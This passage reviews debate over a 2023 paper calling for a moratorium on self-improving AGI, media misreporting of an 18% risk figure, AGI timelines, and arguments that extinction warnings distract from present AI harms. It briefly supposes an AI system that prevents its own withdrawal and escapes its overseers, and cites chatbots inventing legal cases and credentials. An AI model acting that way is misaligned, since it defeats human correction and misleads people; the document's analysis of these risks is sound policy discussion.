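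A sceptic can reject several steps in these arguments about what could go wrong. Developers might learn to specify goals well, or improvement might slow as the easy gains run out. Federspiel and colleagues therefore used a survey to indicate how likely disaster was.

### The 18% figure

The Daily Mail reported in its story *'AI is an existential threat to humanity'* that the paper cited a survey of members of an AI society, in which 18% of participants believed AGI would be existentially catastrophic. The newspaper concluded that nearly one in five AI experts agreed with the doctors.

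The figure probably comes from a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, carried out between 2012 and 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains that they approached 550 people with varying claims to expertise. Respondents from the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. An overall average of 18% would fall between the two. If this is the source, the paper presented an average probability as a share of people.

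An average estimate of 18% is very different from 18% of experts believing that catastrophe will happen. If 100 experts each put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, the average is 18%, but none of them believes it will happen. The average is also 18% if 18 experts are certain of catastrophe and the other 82 rule it out, and in that case there is a committed minority of the kind the Daily Mail described.

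The 18% figure is also high compared with later surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the typical answer was about 5%, according to Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, reports on a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, which suggested that most were not worried about an existential threat. All these numbers are opinions about an event with no precedent, and knowing how to build a system does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. But the case for a moratorium does not depend on the risk being as high as 18%, since few people would board an aircraft with even a 5% chance of crashing.

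### When AGI might arrive

The paper's estimate that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2065 now looks late. Armitage reports that in 2022 AI researchers gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2060, and that in 2023 they gave it an even chance by 2047. Such estimates are imprecise because they vary widely with the wording of the question. In the same 2023 survey, researchers gave full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116, 69 years later, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do their jobs as well.

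Some more recent predictions give much shorter timelines. Armitage quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, though Altman has a commercial interest in people believing this. In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. The scenario describes one possible course of events, and its milestone is close but not identical to the survey's. It puts that milestone less than three years away, compared with at least 17 years in the 2023 paper.

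If the predictions of a shorter timeline are right, the moratorium is more urgent but also harder to achieve, because governments would have far less time to negotiate an international agreement.

### Precaution and its limits

Federspiel and colleagues base their case on the precautionary principle, under which people should act to reduce a grave possible harm before they know how likely it is. Applied to AGI, the principle shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a self-improving system could be controlled before they built one. It is more persuasive here than for most technologies because there may be no chance to correct a mistake. A regulator can withdraw a mammography tool that begins to miss cancers, but monitoring after release is little use against a system that could prevent its own withdrawal.

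But delay has drawbacks too. AGI might cure diseases, and people who die of those diseases during a moratorium won't benefit from a safer version later. More advanced technology might even save humanity from some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. How much weight these drawbacks deserve depends partly on what happens during the pause. McCoy wants it to last until there are adequate legal and regulatory safeguards. But laws could require companies to keep their AGI under control before anyone had found a reliable way to do it, so the legal condition could be met while the danger remained.

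It is also unclear what the moratorium would forbid. A company might use AI to write much of the code for its next model while people still direct the research. That would not be the self-improving AGI the paper describes, but there is no obvious point at which one becomes the other. A workable rule would need to limit how much of the work on its successor an AI may do, and the paper proposes no such limit. It stresses that countries must cooperate and avoid an AI "arms race", since a moratorium in only some of them could let the others take the lead.

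### The anti-nuclear precedent

In the paper, Armitage asks doctors to follow the example of the physicians who campaigned against nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, IPPNW brought together doctors from both sides of the Cold War to explain what a nuclear war would do to health. Armitage thinks a similar coalition could be effective on AI, because health professionals have the public's trust, experience in explaining risk and networks that cross borders.

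The comparison with nuclear war suggests that doctors can get a hearing, but they have less evidence to offer about AGI. Doctors who warned about nuclear war could describe the burns and radiation sickness of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and could count the hospital beds that would be left after an attack. AGI has caused no casualties for them to describe, and medical training gives them no special knowledge of the central question, whether such a machine could be controlled. They can speak with more authority about unemployment, autonomous weapons and engineered diseases.

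The BMJ's 2019 editorial credits the medical community with a key role in earlier weapons bans, including the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. An AGI ban would have the same weakness if the leading AI countries and companies ignored it.

### How the press and other doctors responded

The paper attracted wide coverage, helped by its timing. Elon Musk and hundreds of experts had called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to warn about AI. But much of the coverage misstated the paper's proposal. BMJ Group headed its press release with a call for a "halt to AI R&D", which is far broader than the moratorium in the abstract. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) also failed to mention that the moratorium applied only to AGI, as did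 AFP. The Guardian's story, which The Irish Times carried, included this limit, as did Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ*.

| Version | What should stop or be restrained |
| --- | --- |
| The paper's abstract | Development of self-improving AGI |
| BMJ Group's press release | AI research and development |
| Axios | AI in general, to be "reined in" until properly regulated |
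| AFP, in The Star | No specific demand, but a mention of growing calls to halt work on AI |
| Daily Mail | Development of AI |
| The Guardian | Development of AGI |
| Becker's Hospital Review | Development of self-improving AGI |

The difference matters to the journals' readers because a literal halt to AI research would have stopped trials of mammography tools, and the moratorium proposed in the paper's abstract would not have. McCoy may have added to the confusion. In the remarks that Advisory Board quotes, he moves from the risks of AI in medicine to the need for a moratorium without saying that it would apply only to AGI. The Irish Times also called the paper an open letter in its headline, perhaps confusing it with the one from March.

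Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal. The closest in the BMJ journals is a 2024 Journal of Medical Ethics article arguing that warnings of extinction distract from present harms.

The 2023 paper started little discussion among doctors, if Armitage is right. In *Artificial general intelligence* (Armitage, 2025), a May article for the British Journal of General Practice's online magazine, he wrote that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat from AGI. In the longer article, published in September, he described the attention to it in the medical literature as "very little". That article makes much the same case as the 2023 paper, including the comparison with IPPNW, but never mentions the paper in the text. Its proposals are milder. Armitage wants doctors to study the health effects of AI, work with safety researchers and press for better governance, but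 he does not ask for a moratorium.

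## The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Armitage thought that doctors paid too little attention to AGI. *AI and the falling sky*, a 2024 paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics by Jecker, Atuire and other ethicists, had already made nearly the opposite complaint about public debate as a whole. It argues that the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI is causing now, and from its benefits. It opens with a Buddhist tale in which a ripe fruit falls on a hare's head, and the hare decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede.

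Their conclusion is milder than the tale suggests. They recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other ethical concerns. They are more critical in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, their post for a BMJ blog, where they complain that catastrophising "sells too well". Someone who read only the post might think they wanted to stop discussing existential risk.

### Who is giving the warnings

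Many prominent warnings come from people who run or fund AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI also lead the debate about its ethics. The bias need not be deliberate. Jecker said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the industry don't have to worry about a sexist or ableist algorithm refusing them a job or a loan.

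As evidence of the industry's influence, the article cites a Stanford report as finding that authors with industry ties produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics "year over year" between 2014 and 2022. But "year over year" normally describes growth, and academics could still have published far more than the industry even if the industry's output grew by 71% in a year.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. It is also unclear whether extinction warnings serve AI companies' interests. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts the companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He

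 argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think this would be a risky strategy, because frightened voters and politicians would probably want more regulation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so this side has an interest too. Many academics with no AI company to promote have also warned of extinction.

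### Longtermism and people alive now

Jecker and colleagues trace much of the alarm to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists base their case partly on the claim that, if humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive today. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore thinks it short-sighted to risk that future for an advantage limited to the present.

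Jecker and colleagues object that a theory about maximising good can justify sacrificing living people to prevent a disaster that may never come. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that the view favours moving resources from problems such as global poverty to preventing extinction. Jecker and colleagues also doubt that longtermists can speak for all humanity, since a magazine article they quote describes the typical effective altruist as a white male graduate in his twenties from North America or Europe. They add that the philosophy behind the movement is utilitarian and characteristically Western, whereas many other traditions start from a person's ties to family and community.

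MacAskill compares longtermists with abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thanked. Jecker and colleagues answer that those campaigners responded to injustices of their own time. They add that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity "are not wronged by never having existed".

Even if that is right, it applies only to people who would never be born. An AI that wiped out humanity would also kill everyone alive at the time, about eight billion people if it happened soon, and it would certainly wrong them. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so it would take more than 130 years to kill as many.

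The article quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" The arithmetic shows that someone can worry about extinction without being a longtermist, but it doesn't settle her question. Nets reliably save lives, while nobody knows how much a donation to AI safety reduces the chance of catastrophe, or whether that chance is anywhere near 1%.

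Jecker and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend taking the risk seriously without assuming that longtermism is the best response. According to *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats*, Ord also holds that existential risks matter under various moral theories. The African ethics that Jecker and colleagues offer as an alternative may be one such theory. They say it can permit some partiality towards people alive now, but they also cite the philosopher Behrens, who finds in African thought a sense of family that includes past, present and future generations. People who think of their descendants as family have a strong reason to prevent extinction.

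### Nuclear weapons, climate change and lost benefits

The article compares AI with nuclear weapons, climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and calls it "a plausible assumption" that these are at least as likely as AI to become existential threats. If so, halting AI while doing little about them would be inconsistent.

Jecker and colleagues cite no evidence for the assumption. The millions of deaths, famine and loss of entire communities they describe would be terrible, but would fall short of the extinction or permanent decline that their definition of existential risk requires. In *The Precipice*, which they quote for its defence of longtermism, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 for AI and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These estimates are one longtermist's judgements and could be badly wrong, but anyone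 who treats the risks as equal needs some reason to reject a hundredfold difference.

The comparison is useful even if the assumption is wrong. Antimicrobial resistance already kills more than a million people a year, which is reason enough to act on it. Jecker and colleagues also point out that the risks interact. AI could speed up research on green technology, but it uses energy and can spread misinformation about climate change or disease. They therefore favour policies that reduce several risks at once, such as stronger international institutions. The charge of inconsistency is weaker, because a government that halted AGI and neglected nuclear weapons could become consistent by doing more about nuclear weapons.

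Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. The article's examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and may speed up drug discovery, and halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics found with the help of AI. All of these came from narrow AI, which a moratorium on self-improving AGI would not affect. Jecker and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that it might be impossible in practice to tell which research is existentially risky. That is a fair objection to the 2023 proposal, which did not distinguish between risky research and other research.

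### The five present harms

Jecker and colleagues want people to notice algorithmic bias, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of human creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. Their discussion of these harms is the best-documented part of the article. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. A US court fined a lawyer $5,000 for submitting a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When someone asked GPT-4 how it knew so much about a diabetes drug, it replied that it had a master's degree in public health and a family history of diabetes.

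Some people are missing from the data altogether, which is a less visible problem. The article cites a 2018 estimate that an average US household could generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique generated none. A health tool built on such data could work badly in Mozambique without anyone there having been able to influence it.

Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists by the journal Nature as evidence that others share their priorities. In the poll, 69% said AI tools could lead to more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding, and 58% said results could entrench bias. But the poll was about AI in science, so it is weak evidence of how the same people would rank the risks of bias and extinction.

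### Replies in the Journal of Medical Ethics

The journal published several responses to the article. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, supported it but criticized longtermists more harshly, accusing them of letting abstract, uncertain benefits for an infinite number of people outweigh concrete harms to people now. Tumilty called this "a nifty trick" that often serves longtermists' own status, power and profit. Ye (2024), in *Address health inequities among human beings is an ethical matter of urgency*, gave priority to health inequities whether or not anyone develops more powerful AI.

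In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) seek a middle position. They warn that extreme longtermism could permit people to neglect or even harm much of humanity today for the sake of a larger number of future people. They propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that considers both present needs and future risks and draws on diverse ethical frameworks.

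Another commentary agreed that existential risk attracts attention, but argued that this attention had not brought a matching share of money or practical work. If so, extinction could dominate the headlines without taking much funding from work on bias or privacy. The commentary proposed using the attention to interest people in AI ethics more broadly. Jecker and colleagues replied to their critics in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), whose title repeats their original complaint.

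### Does one risk crowd out another?

Distraction is important to Jecker and colleagues' case, but they don't measure it. The nearest thing to a measurement is MacAskill's concession about where longtermists think resources should go, which doesn't show what newspapers, voters or legislators neglect.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains how extinction warnings could either reduce or increase coverage of present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a month on the dangers of AI, eight of them on present harms and two on extinction. If the total stays at ten and articles on extinction rise to six, only four remain for present harms. But the warnings might make readers more interested in AI's dangers generally, so that the newspaper runs eighteen articles, twelve of them on present harms.

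Häggström, who says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, describes two early studies that point towards the second outcome. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics increased over the rest of 2023 after GPT-4 and two open letters put extinction in the news that spring. However, GPT-4 itself made people more interested in AI, so this doesn't show what effect the warnings had, and they could have slowed the increase. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling problems in AI ethics.

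*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three later, much larger experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. All participants then rated what AI might do.

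The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the objection would predict, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

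This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect individual readers in the short term. But the participants rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious without choosing between them, while a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

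There is less evidence about legislators. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, but Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. So politicians didn't forget present harms, though they might have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to keep an AI under human control.

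Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This casts doubt on both the fear that talk of extinction will drown out other issues and the hope of building a movement on it.

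### The moratorium paper under the same objections

Jecker and colleagues do not discuss the 2023 moratorium paper, although it appeared in a sister journal ten months before the Journal of Medical Ethics accepted theirs. Most of their objections are about technology leaders and longtermists, so they apply poorly to the moratorium paper.

| Objection in *AI and the falling sky* | How far it applies to the 2023 paper |
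| --- | --- |
| People who profit from AI are leading the debate | Hardly at all: its authors were doctors and public health experts |
| Longtermism neglects people alive now | Hardly at all: it argues from precaution, and three of its four threats come from existing kinds of AI |
| Warnings about AI ignore other existential risks | Hardly at all: two of its authors held senior posts in a federation against nuclear weapons |
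| Halting AI would sacrifice benefits | Partly: narrow AI could continue, but any benefits that need AGI would have to wait |
| Nobody can say in practice which research is too risky | Fully |

Both papers also object to concentrated power. Federspiel and colleagues complain that automation has shifted income to the owners of capital, and Jecker and colleagues want ethicists to begin with the power of the largest AI companies. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) asked the global health community both to respond to existential risk and to protect health equity.

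They still disagree about whether to stop developing AGI, and that depends largely on how to treat a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that had also called for less talk of doomsday, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could cause human extinction. On this view, anyone who wants to set the danger aside has to be extremely sure that it is tiny.

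Jecker and colleagues object that forecasts of AI catastrophe can't draw on empirical evidence. They quote the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that there are no actuarial statistics for AI as there are for asteroid strikes. But Yudkowsky was arguing that nobody can use such statistics to show that the probability is small. Missing data make both confident warnings and confident reassurances less credible. They also quote a statement from a 2008 book that AI is not an "imminent" catastrophic risk, but the technology was far less advanced then.

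In the traditional version of the tale of the hare, a lion stops the stampede, goes back to the tree with the hare, finds the fruit and returns to reassure the other animals. Nobody can yet check warnings about AGI in this way.

Price's principle is also limited because it requires people to take the risk seriously but doesn't specify how. A government could do so by funding research, inspecting AI companies or imposing a moratorium. Jecker and colleagues say they take the risk seriously, and they suggest ordinary safety methods: a safety culture in the companies, protections built into systems from the start, and preparation for crises. Federspiel and colleagues would stop work on self-improving AGI until adequate laws were in place. The ordinary methods are the better choice if they would work on a machine more capable than its overseers, but neither paper does much to establish whether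 they would.
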